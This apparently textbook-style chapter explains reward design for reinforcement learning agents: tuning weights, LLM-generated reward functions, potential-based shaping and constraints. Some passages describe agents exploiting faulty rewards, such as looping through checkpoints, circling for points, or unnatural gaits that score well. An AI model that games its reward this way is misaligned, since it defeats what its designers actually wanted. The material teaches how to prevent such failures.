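Booth and colleagues studied this practice with Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water task that Muslimani and colleagues later used in their first study. The task comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Food and water lie in different corners of a grid with inner walls, and the agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% on each step.

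The true measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer sets four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| Reward function | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True measure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best found by Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Participant 23 in Booth and colleagues' study | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
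| Participant 25 in the same study | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

### Weights that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues first tested whether weights that work for one learner also work for another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and varied only the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, agents avoided hunger on about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. The best policy is the same at both discount factors, because the agent can escape the −1 only by drinking and then eating. The higher discount factor must therefore have made that policy harder to learn.

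The ranking of the reward functions by success also changed almost completely between settings. Kendall's tau-b, the measure behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 0 means no relation. Across four learning algorithms tested on 107 reward functions, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A designer who tunes weights on one learner may end up with weights that suit only that learner, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*.

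The correlations probably overstate the problem, because each result was the average of only ten training runs, and chance variation lowers correlations. In the most extreme case, agents avoided hunger on 232,055 of a million steps with one algorithm and on 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated that test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still ninefold, but much of the original difference had been due to chance.

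For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 reward functions was the true measure itself.

### Thirty experts set four weights

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to choose the weights, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents would get a bonus. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 97% added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone.

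The researchers checked the submitted weights by calculating the best policy for each reward function and counting how often it avoided hunger. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to a policy that did as well as possible on this true measure, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted weights under which a worse behaviour earned the most reward.

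Participant 23's weights show how distance can reverse the order. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. An agent that reaches the food can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty. Nine of those steps earn 1 and the tenth earns 0.5, so the meal is worth 4.5 more than staying at the water. The agent must then walk back hungry and thirsty, which earns −0.05 per step instead of 0.5. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the walk takes three steps between the closest corners and costs 1.65. Between the farthest corners it takes nine steps and costs 4.95, more than the meal gained. (This ignores discounting and the trips on which thirst returns before the agent reaches the food, which make eating less attractive still.)

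Most participants never made this kind of comparison. According to Booth and colleagues, 83% judged how good each situation was by itself and gave the best one the highest number. Participant 25 reasoned this way and submitted weights under which the best policy was to drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participant 23, who was one of them, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted weights that included one.

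The evidence that participants overfitted is weaker. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and passed the easier check, 15 had rejected a reward function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. But a difference of 20,000 steps in a million counted as better, and the test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so their final choice may have been the best one for the agent they were training.

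Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that the designer can tune as a setting of the learning algorithm. This also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, because the tuned reward no longer serves as the measure of success. *LiveTune* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues, 2024) let users change the Hungry-Thirsty weights during training and reported a fivefold improvement over its baseline. Faster tuning does not remove the need for a separate task reward, because a user who can change the weights at any moment still has to know which behaviour is better.

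### Why a different reward can teach better

Singh and colleagues define the *optimal reward* for a learner as the one that leads it to do best on the true measure, averaged over the environments it might face. For a learner with limited time or ability, the optimal reward may differ from the true measure, which is a good reason to train it on something else.

Researchers tested 3,240 sets of weights in the Hungry-Thirsty environment. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps and had to discover where the food and water were. Many reward functions led to more eating than any that ignored thirst, and all of these more successful functions penalized thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04 per step, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some weights made drinking so rewarding that agents did not eat often enough.

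With the best weights, staying at the water earns −0.01 per step, while every step after a meal earns at least 0.5. The thirst penalty therefore makes water easier to learn about without rewarding the agent more for staying there than for eating.

A second task shows how such a reward can prepare an agent for a goal it has not yet encountered. The agent could get food only by opening a box and eating immediately. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, half of the agent's life, so the true measure stayed at zero whatever the agent did. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes early and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared.

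Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested when the advantage disappears. A simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the nearest worm was beyond that distance, every action looked equally good and the bird moved at random. The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position, which made its search more systematic. This helped birds with intermediate foresight, sometimes as much as planning two steps farther would have. It did not help birds that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because they could already find the best route to any worm.

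The same extra reward helped even more when the bird could see a worm only by standing on it. These are the numbers of worms eaten per 1,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on worms eaten | 0.009 |
| Trained on worms eaten and the extra reward | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The true measure led to worse results than random movement, probably because the bird planned with a wrong model of where worms appear and had no reason to explore.

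The argument therefore applies to learners that cannot see, remember or plan well enough, or that have too little time to learn. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a different reward.

A stronger learner may even do worse with weights tuned for a weaker one. In the last experiment, the best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for trying neglected actions. With these weights, a bird that always knew where the worm was would still earn most of its reward by varying its movements. Similarly, the delivery robot at *c* = 5 delivers parcels as long as it is too limited to learn the loop. Sorg and colleagues chose new weights for each level of foresight, so they did not test what happens when a stronger agent is given a weaker agent's reward. The sudden drops in true reward that Pan and colleagues found are better evidence of that danger.

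### Letting the final goal choose the weights

If the best weights depend on the learner, they should change as it improves. A program can do this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the agent to maximise a weighted reward, and the outer loop changes the weights, keeping the changes that improve results on the final goal. Singh and colleagues tried every set of weights on their list, which is impractical for large tasks. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead adjusted the reward during the agent's lifetime.

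*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes using an outer loop to train agents for Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing, so the researchers gave each agent its own weights for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.

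Thirty agents trained at once in games of two against two. From time to time, the program compared two agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. If one was weaker, it received a copy of the stronger agent's policy and reward weights. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before its weights could change again.

This process limits the harm from setting a weight too high. An agent that kept picking up the flag without capturing it could earn a high return in the inner loop, but it would lose games, and a copy of a better agent would soon replace it.

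Early in training, agents had a large weight for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end. The process resembles the schedule that Knox and colleagues proposed for crash penalties, except that game results determined the changes.

The finished agents won more often than strong human players. Agents trained on the game's standard points performed worse, but they also differed in network design and choice of opponents, so the comparison does not show how much the weights contributed.

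An outer loop takes a lot of training, because the effect of each change of weights is visible only after the agent has trained further. Jaderberg and colleagues also note that the loop is greedy, meaning that it favours the weights that win now even if others would lead to better play later. And it can select only against exploits that occur in its environments, as Metoyer's reset button showed.

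### The hand-set weights of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system mentioned earlier, reached a similar level with weights that people chose. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how team members who knew the game wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, and made only minor changes later. These are some of the weights:

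| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | All five heroes |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Some of these weights are misleading on their own. For example, the weight for killing an enemy is negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the designers wanted to lower the total reward for a kill.

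A barracks was worth more than a win for less than four minutes at the start of a game, because the system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes. After 45 minutes, a typical length for a game, a barracks was worth 0.6.

The same applies to gold. Later in training, when the five heroes shared all rewards equally, it took about 4,200 units of gold to match a win, rather than 834. At 45 minutes into a game, it took about 41,500. Winning therefore counted for much more in the reward function than it appears to from the list of weights.

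The designers still had to correct unexpected behaviour. The five heroes began to move as a group and fight everyone they met, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The designers responded with the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map. A later test without the penalty showed that it had made little difference, so further training might have solved the problem without it.

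Berner and colleagues also found direct evidence of a gap between the reward and the final goal. While looking for a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the new version beat the old one in about 55% of games. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because the change left the total shaped reward about the same.

OpenAI Five still beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only the result, agents learned to beat a simple scripted opponent consistently, but much more slowly. The hand-set weights mainly saved training time. Their designers could also check the weights against the win rate, which a faulty reward function cannot inflate. OpenAI Five and the Capture the Flag agents played different games, so their results cannot show whether an outer loop would have found better weights for Dota 2.

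### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now do much of this tuning. Instead of choosing numbers for a fixed list of events, they write the whole reward function as a short program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), published in October, compares such methods in a common test framework called BIRD. It describes them all as versions of one loop:

1. A language model proposes reward functions from a description of the task, often with the environment's code.
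2. The system rejects candidates that contain errors or fail other checks.
3. It trains an agent on each remaining candidate.
4. It evaluates the agents, using either the benchmark's own measure or a model that watches images of their behaviour.
5. It selects one or more candidates and returns feedback to the language model for the next round.

In one round of a method called Eureka, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka then prompted the model to improve the best one.

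The BIRD researchers compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated tasks, usually training 40 agents per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The results of the other five methods were hard to tell apart.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices, such as giving the language model advice on reward design or asking it to explain its intentions. Most had no clear benefit, including many of the researchers' own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

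- evaluating the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training;
- summarising the feedback to the language model;
- judging candidates by whether the agent completed the task;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

Two new methods built from simple choices came first and second overall. One of them never saw the benchmark's score during its search.

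Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers suggest that most reward functions were weighted sums, so later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. They also measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the *reference reward* supplied with the environment. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Reward functions closer to the reference did not produce better agents. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that a good reward for training need not resemble the measure of success.

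### The measure that judges the search

A search for weights is only as good as the measure used to judge the candidates. In Capture the Flag, that measure was winning. In BIRD's tests with humanoid robots, most methods selected candidates by the reference reward, which people had written by hand from terms such as posture, speed and effort. If that reward ranks behaviours wrongly, a better search will more reliably select weights that produce the wrong behaviour.

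Two of the researchers watched clips of the trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. Of 67 humanoid agents that were supposed to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

An odd gait may not matter to a designer who cares only about speed, but the raters also gave low scores for completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the humanoid agents averaged 0.33 by the reference reward and 0.10 according to the raters.

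The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained agents, so the mismatch comes from the reference reward, which is too high for these behaviours, rather than from poor learning.

In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A designer who saw only the scores would have kept one agent that did well on the reference reward, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

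The study is small, and both raters were among its authors. They agreed well on whether an agent had completed its task (a rank correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54), so naturalness would be hard to use as a measure in most tasks. The humanoid robots were an exception, receiving the lowest possible naturalness rating in 70 of 73 cases.

Using a model as the judge does not solve the problem. For poor agents, Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters' were, but for the best agents its average error was 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. The samples were too small for the exact difference to be reliable. In some clips, the camera angle hid the result that mattered, but the model scored them anyway. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves.

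## Rewarding sub-goals without changing the ranking

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, lets a designer add sub-goal rewards of any size without changing which behaviour scores best, provided the reward for the final goal is right. It adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts reward when the agent leaves.

### The rule and its proof

The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which usually reflects how close the state is to the final goal. On each step from a state *s* to a state *s*′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

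γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. For example, the first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁) and the second subtracts the same amount. These pairs cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and the sum shrinks to

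γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

The start term, Φ(*s*₀), is the same for every run from the same state. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the end term goes to zero as γⁿ shrinks. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every run by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

Suppose the delivery robot's checkpoint has a potential of *b* and all other states have a potential of 0. Entering the checkpoint gives a reward of γ*b*. Leaving on the next step gives −*b*, which is discounted by one more step to −γ*b*, so the two rewards cancel. With γ = 0.9 and *b* = 5, the robot receives 4.5 on entering and −5 on leaving, and the −5 is discounted to −4.5 at the time of entry. If the robot in run B makes this trip three times and leaves for the last time on step 7, its return is 0, as under the true reward. Run A's return is still 5.90. An ordinary checkpoint reward of 5 made looping the better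 run, but run A stays ahead with a potential of 5 or even 5,000.

Waiting at the checkpoint doesn't help either. Each step there brings a penalty of (1 − γ)*b*, or 0.5. If the agent stays forever, the discounted penalties add up to *b*, the same as the penalty for leaving at once.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers any environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. With γ below 1 and any bounded potential, a policy is optimal under the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal under the original one. Klassen derives this from the identity

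*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and *Q*′ is the same quantity under the shaped reward. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. A similar identity holds for every policy, which means that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. Without discounting, the theorem needs an extra condition, that every policy eventually reaches a state where the rewards stop.

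The cancellation happens within each run, whatever the agent knows. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the guarantee therefore extends to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

The theorem also has a converse. Any shaping reward that depends on the step taken and does not have the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that the potential-based form is necessary only for a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment behaves. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment, as an ordinary checkpoint reward of 4 was while the robot's battery lasted seven steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another example, a bonus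 whose average over the possible next states is the same for every state and action. But the designer has to know the probabilities of those next states to check that property.

### Paying for a sub-goal once

A potential based on the robot's current location can reward it for being at the checkpoint, but designers more often want to reward it for having reached the checkpoint at any time in the episode. They can do this by setting Φ to *b* once the robot has reached the checkpoint and to 0 before then. The state must then include whether the robot has reached the checkpoint.

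With *b* = 5 and γ = 0.9, run A produces these payments:

| Step | Event | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks towards the checkpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Reaches the checkpoint | +4.5 | +4.05 |
| 3 to 5 | Walks on | −0.5 per step | −1.10 in total |
| 6 | Delivers, and the episode ends | −5 | −2.95 |

The total is zero. The robot receives a bonus for reaching the checkpoint, then loses 0.5 per step until the end, when the bonus is deducted. Returning to the checkpoint earns no second bonus, because the potential is already 5. If the robot stops at the checkpoint, the bonus is still deducted when its battery runs out.

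The shaping reward can help the robot learn even though the robot later loses it. A robot that acts at random reaches the checkpoint far more often than the door, so the shaping reward gives it something to learn from long before its first delivery. Bahrpeyma notes that for simple methods such as Q-learning, a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(*s*) to the initial estimates for each state. Following Sutton and Barto's advice to put such knowledge into the initial estimates instead of the reward therefore produces much the same learner.

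*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that an ordinary one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which runs score higher. Suppose a second route bypasses the checkpoint and reaches the door in five steps instead of six. The true returns are 6.56 for this short route and 5.90 for the long route through the checkpoint. An ordinary bonus of 1 for the checkpoint raises the long route to 6.80 and reverses the order, as would any bonus above 0.73. With a potential, the short route scores higher for every *b*.

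The same idea works for a series of sub-goals. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 paper in which an agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. There is no discounting. If *t* is the estimated number of steps for the whole task and *n* is the number of flags collected so far, the potential is

Φ = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5)/5.

The potential starts at −0.9*t*, rises by 0.2*t* with each flag and reaches 0 at the goal, so the agent receives 0.2*t* once for each flag and the remaining 0.1*t* at the goal. Because the potential starts below zero, nothing is deducted at the end. The agent receives the same 0.9*t* from shaping on every run that reaches the goal, however often it returns to an earlier flag.

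### How episodes end

In an episode, the end term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) doesn't fade away. It depends on where the run stops, so it can change the ranking. Grześ shows this with a choice between two final states:

| Final state | True reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward with final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

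The agent should choose the second state, but the faulty shaping makes it choose the first at any discount factor above about 0.10. Counting the potential of a run's last state as zero fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another run.

Designers can easily overlook this rule for episodes that end without success. Suppose the robot's one-time potential drops to zero on delivery but not when the battery runs out. A robot that reaches the checkpoint and then stands still until its battery runs out keeps the checkpoint bonus, worth γ⁷*b*, or 0.48*b*. If *b* is above 12.3, this is worth more than a delivery.

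When a time limit exists only for training, the right potential at the cut-off depends on how the learner counts rewards. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. This is right if the learner counts only the rewards up to the cut-off. But many learners add an estimate of the rewards the agent would have received had the run continued. That estimate already subtracts the last state's potential, so the potential there should keep its usual value.

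Leaving the potential in place at the end of an episode may cause only a small error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this at a limit of 324 steps with γ = 0.99, and calculated that the end term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. Without discounting, the end term would not shrink.

### Mismatched discounts and changing potentials

The γ in the shaping formula has to be the one the agent uses for its return. A natural mistake is to leave γ out and add Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). The robot then gets *b* for entering the checkpoint, gets nothing for staying and loses *b* when it leaves. For a robot whose battery never runs out, a delivery is worth 7.29 at the checkpoint. If *b* is 8, the robot loses more by leaving than the delivery is worth, so the best policy is to stay at the checkpoint for ever.

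More generally, let the shaping formula use a discount factor *g* while the agent uses γ. Entering the checkpoint and never leaving then earns

*b*(*g* − γ)/(1 − γ).

This is zero only if the agent and the shaping formula use the same discount factor. If a designer raises the agent's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 but forgets to change the shaping formula, the result is −9*b*. The per-step penalty after reaching the sub-goal is then ten times too large, so an agent may avoid the sub-goal even when it lies on the best route.

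Potentials may also change during training, for example because the designer or a program improves its estimate of how promising each state is. The original proof assumed a fixed potential, and *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended it to changing ones. The amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state has to equal the potential used when it arrived, even if the state's potential has changed since. Suppose the robot enters the checkpoint when its potential is 5, and the potential falls to 2 before it leaves. If the program subtracts 2, the robot gains 4.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.7. If it subtracts 5, the amounts added and subtracted cancel as before.

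Learners that reuse stored experience can break this rule by accident. According to Bahrpeyma, a program that updates the arrival potential of a stored step but not the departure potential loses the guarantee. Updating both keeps the correct form, but the learner's target then shifts whenever the potential changes, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner will learn under those conditions.

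### Faster or slower learning

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly an agent finds it. In the ideal case, Φ equals the best return available from each state. For the robot with unlimited battery, this is 7.29 at the checkpoint and 8.10 one step further on. Moving forward from the checkpoint then earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 8.10 − 7.29 = 0, while standing still earns −0.73 and stepping back earns −1.39. Every step on the best route earns zero and every mistake earns a negative reward, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. However, a designer who already knew these values would have little need for reinforcement learning.

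Even the ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave it to a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial value estimates. Agents learned the route quickly when the estimates started at 0, and more reliably when they started at 0.01. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, they had not settled on the route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates are too low, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it is a mistake. If they are too high, the agent has to try every action, often several times. Müller and Kudenko propose correcting for this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, but this can distort the agent's incentive to end the episode.

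Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several kinds of shaping in 160 training runs. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to the opposite corner, passing through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. It saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five square of cells around or ahead of it, and touching lava ended the episode. One shaping reward used a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another used a potential based on the shortest path around them. A third gave a reward for each reduction in straight-line distance but no penalty for an increase, so it was not potential-based.

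The table shows the success rate averaged over training, with ten runs per entry:

| Training reward | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Progress bonus without charges | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

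None of the 20 agents given a bonus for moving closer, with no penalty for moving away, learned the task. Nearly all their final test episodes contained loops, like the bicycle's circles. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells can earn about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential uses the same distances but penalizes moving away, and most agents trained with it learned the task.

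The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where the main difficulty was finding the gap. Its advantage over the task reward alone was barely statistically significant with the wide view (*p* = 0.0499) but clearer with the narrow one (*p* = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit in the lava task, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the narrow view. Shaping with a potential can therefore be worse than no shaping, even though it preserves the best policy.

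The potentials also made early training more dangerous. Both were negative everywhere except in final states, where they had to be zero. Lava ends the episode, so stepping into it brought an immediate extra reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards for dying and succeeding are equal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not learned that. With the wide view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% under the task reward alone. In a simulation this only wastes time, but on a physical robot it could be a serious objection.

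One failure remains unexplained. In the wall task with the narrow view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned, while all ten agents with the task reward learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still. They added 1 to the potential, which turned this reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed.

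### Sibling Rivalry

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, keep the optimum in a different way. They start from a simple reward for tasks with a goal position. A run earns 1 if it ends at the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal. Reaching the goal is still the best outcome, but an agent can get stuck behind a wall close to the goal if it would first have to move away to get around it. (Without discounting, this distance reward differs only by a constant from the end term that Grześ's zero rule removes.)

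Their method, *Sibling Rivalry*, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. A run that fails then earns

min(0, distance to the other run's end point − distance to the goal).

Suppose a run ends 3 units from the goal. If the other run ended 1 unit from where this one ended, the reward is −2. If it ended 5 units from there, the reward is 0. The agent is penalized less for ending somewhere new than for ending in the same dead end twice. It always trains on the run that ended farther from the goal, but trains on the closer one only if that run succeeded or the two ended within a chosen distance of each other.

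No failed run can earn more than 0 and every successful run earns 1, so a policy that always reaches the goal remains the best. This guarantee is weaker than potential-based shaping's, which preserves the whole ranking. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and averages −4 when it fails, while another succeeds 40% of the time and earns 0 when it fails. The first has the higher success rate, but its expected reward is −1.5, compared with 0.4 for the second.

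In a maze with many dead ends, agents trained on the plain distance reward reached the goal in none of five training runs. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to reach it in all five. A method that treats the places an agent reached as if they had been its goals succeeded in one of five.

In a second task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid with no walls and switched pixels on or off to reproduce a picture. Early in training, random switching usually made the picture worse, so agents trained with the plain distance reward learned not to touch the pixels. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned the task.

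Sibling Rivalry requires pairs of complete runs from controlled starting points, and its distance threshold needs tuning. In long U-shaped mazes, only a narrow range of thresholds worked. Trott and colleagues did not test it against potential-based shaping, so their results do not show which method learns faster. But Sibling Rivalry needs no map of the walls, unlike the shortest-path potential that worked best in the lava task.

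### Newer extensions

Novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, are rarely potential-based and can change the best policy. Recent work corrects for this by subtracting the bonuses later, and Bahrpeyma reviews several such corrections. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (2024) converts the bonuses into potential differences over an episode. Generalized Reward Matching (2024) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, provided that every bonus is subtracted before the episode ends. The amount subtracted grows with the delay to offset discounting. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 requires a subtraction of 1.69 five steps later.

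A third method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (2025), does not require full repayment. It uses the learner's own estimates to adjust any bonus that would otherwise make a worse action look best. In Montezuma's Revenge, this kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, whereas the earlier corrections did no better than learning without the bonuses. The guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, and the correction relies on estimates that may be poor early in training.

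Other researchers use AI models to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to help learn the potential, and keeps improving the potential during training. In principle, the model's mistakes can slow learning but cannot change the ranking of policies, as long as final states have zero potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes a similar use of language models, notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. It does not show whether its own shaping helps, because its pilot experiment ran without the shaping to save computation.

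### A wrong reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, even when that reward is faulty. If the delivery robot's original reward adds 5 for each pass through the checkpoint, looping already scores more than delivering. Any potential changes both returns by the same amount, so looping remains the best policy. A potential for progress along the track might have helped the racing boat discover the finish sooner, but circling in the lagoon would still have scored more. A potential also cannot stop an agent from crashing to escape a per-step penalty.

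To benefit from the guarantee, the designer has to move sub-goals from the original reward into Φ, so that the original reward contains only outcomes that matter for their own sake. Bahrpeyma likewise limits the method's scope to making a known and correct objective easier to learn. If the designer can't write down such an objective, as with most chatbots, there is no correct ranking for Φ to preserve.

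## Replacing or repairing hand-set weights

Potential-based shaping does not correct a wrong ranking, so correcting one requires new information about what the designer wants. The designer can state a limit or an order of priority, or supply judgments from which a program infers the weights.

### Limits instead of weights

A *constraint* replaces a weight with a limit. The agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of some cost at or below a limit *d*. For the delivery robot with a checkpoint weight of 5, the designer could assign a cost of 1 to each run without a delivery and set *d* to 0.05. The robot then has to deliver in at least 95% of its runs.

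The usual training method maximises

return − λ × (average cost − *d*)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a weight that the training program adjusts as it goes. The program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit. While the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ, though never below zero.

In the example, looping earns 11.10 and delivering earns 10.40, so λ settles at about 0.7, the break-even penalty for a run without a delivery. The designer doesn't have to calculate this penalty. The constraint limits the harm from the wrong checkpoint weight but doesn't correct the weight, so looping still earns more before the penalty. The best policy within the limit therefore delivers in exactly 95% of runs and loops in the other 5%.

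In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues used constraints to control characters in video games. Each constraint uses an indicator that is 1 on steps where the character does a particular thing and 0 otherwise, so its limit is a percentage of steps, which is easier to choose than a weight. In one task, the character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time.

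The first experiments used ordinary penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, agents trained with each of the seven weights met it, and many of them also navigated well. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

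Agents trained with a single constraint did better, both meeting it and solving the task. With five constraints, however, the agent met all five but ignored the goal, because it had settled on trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking one. Roy and colleagues solved this by making success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then reached the goal while still meeting the other five constraints.

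The comparison with penalties is not quite fair, because the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps and those with penalties trained for only 3 million. Some of the 343 failures may reflect slow learning rather than wrong weights.

A limit also has to be achievable. When Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to always add up to 1 kept training stable, but no multiplier can make the agent meet an impossible limit.

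### Strict priority

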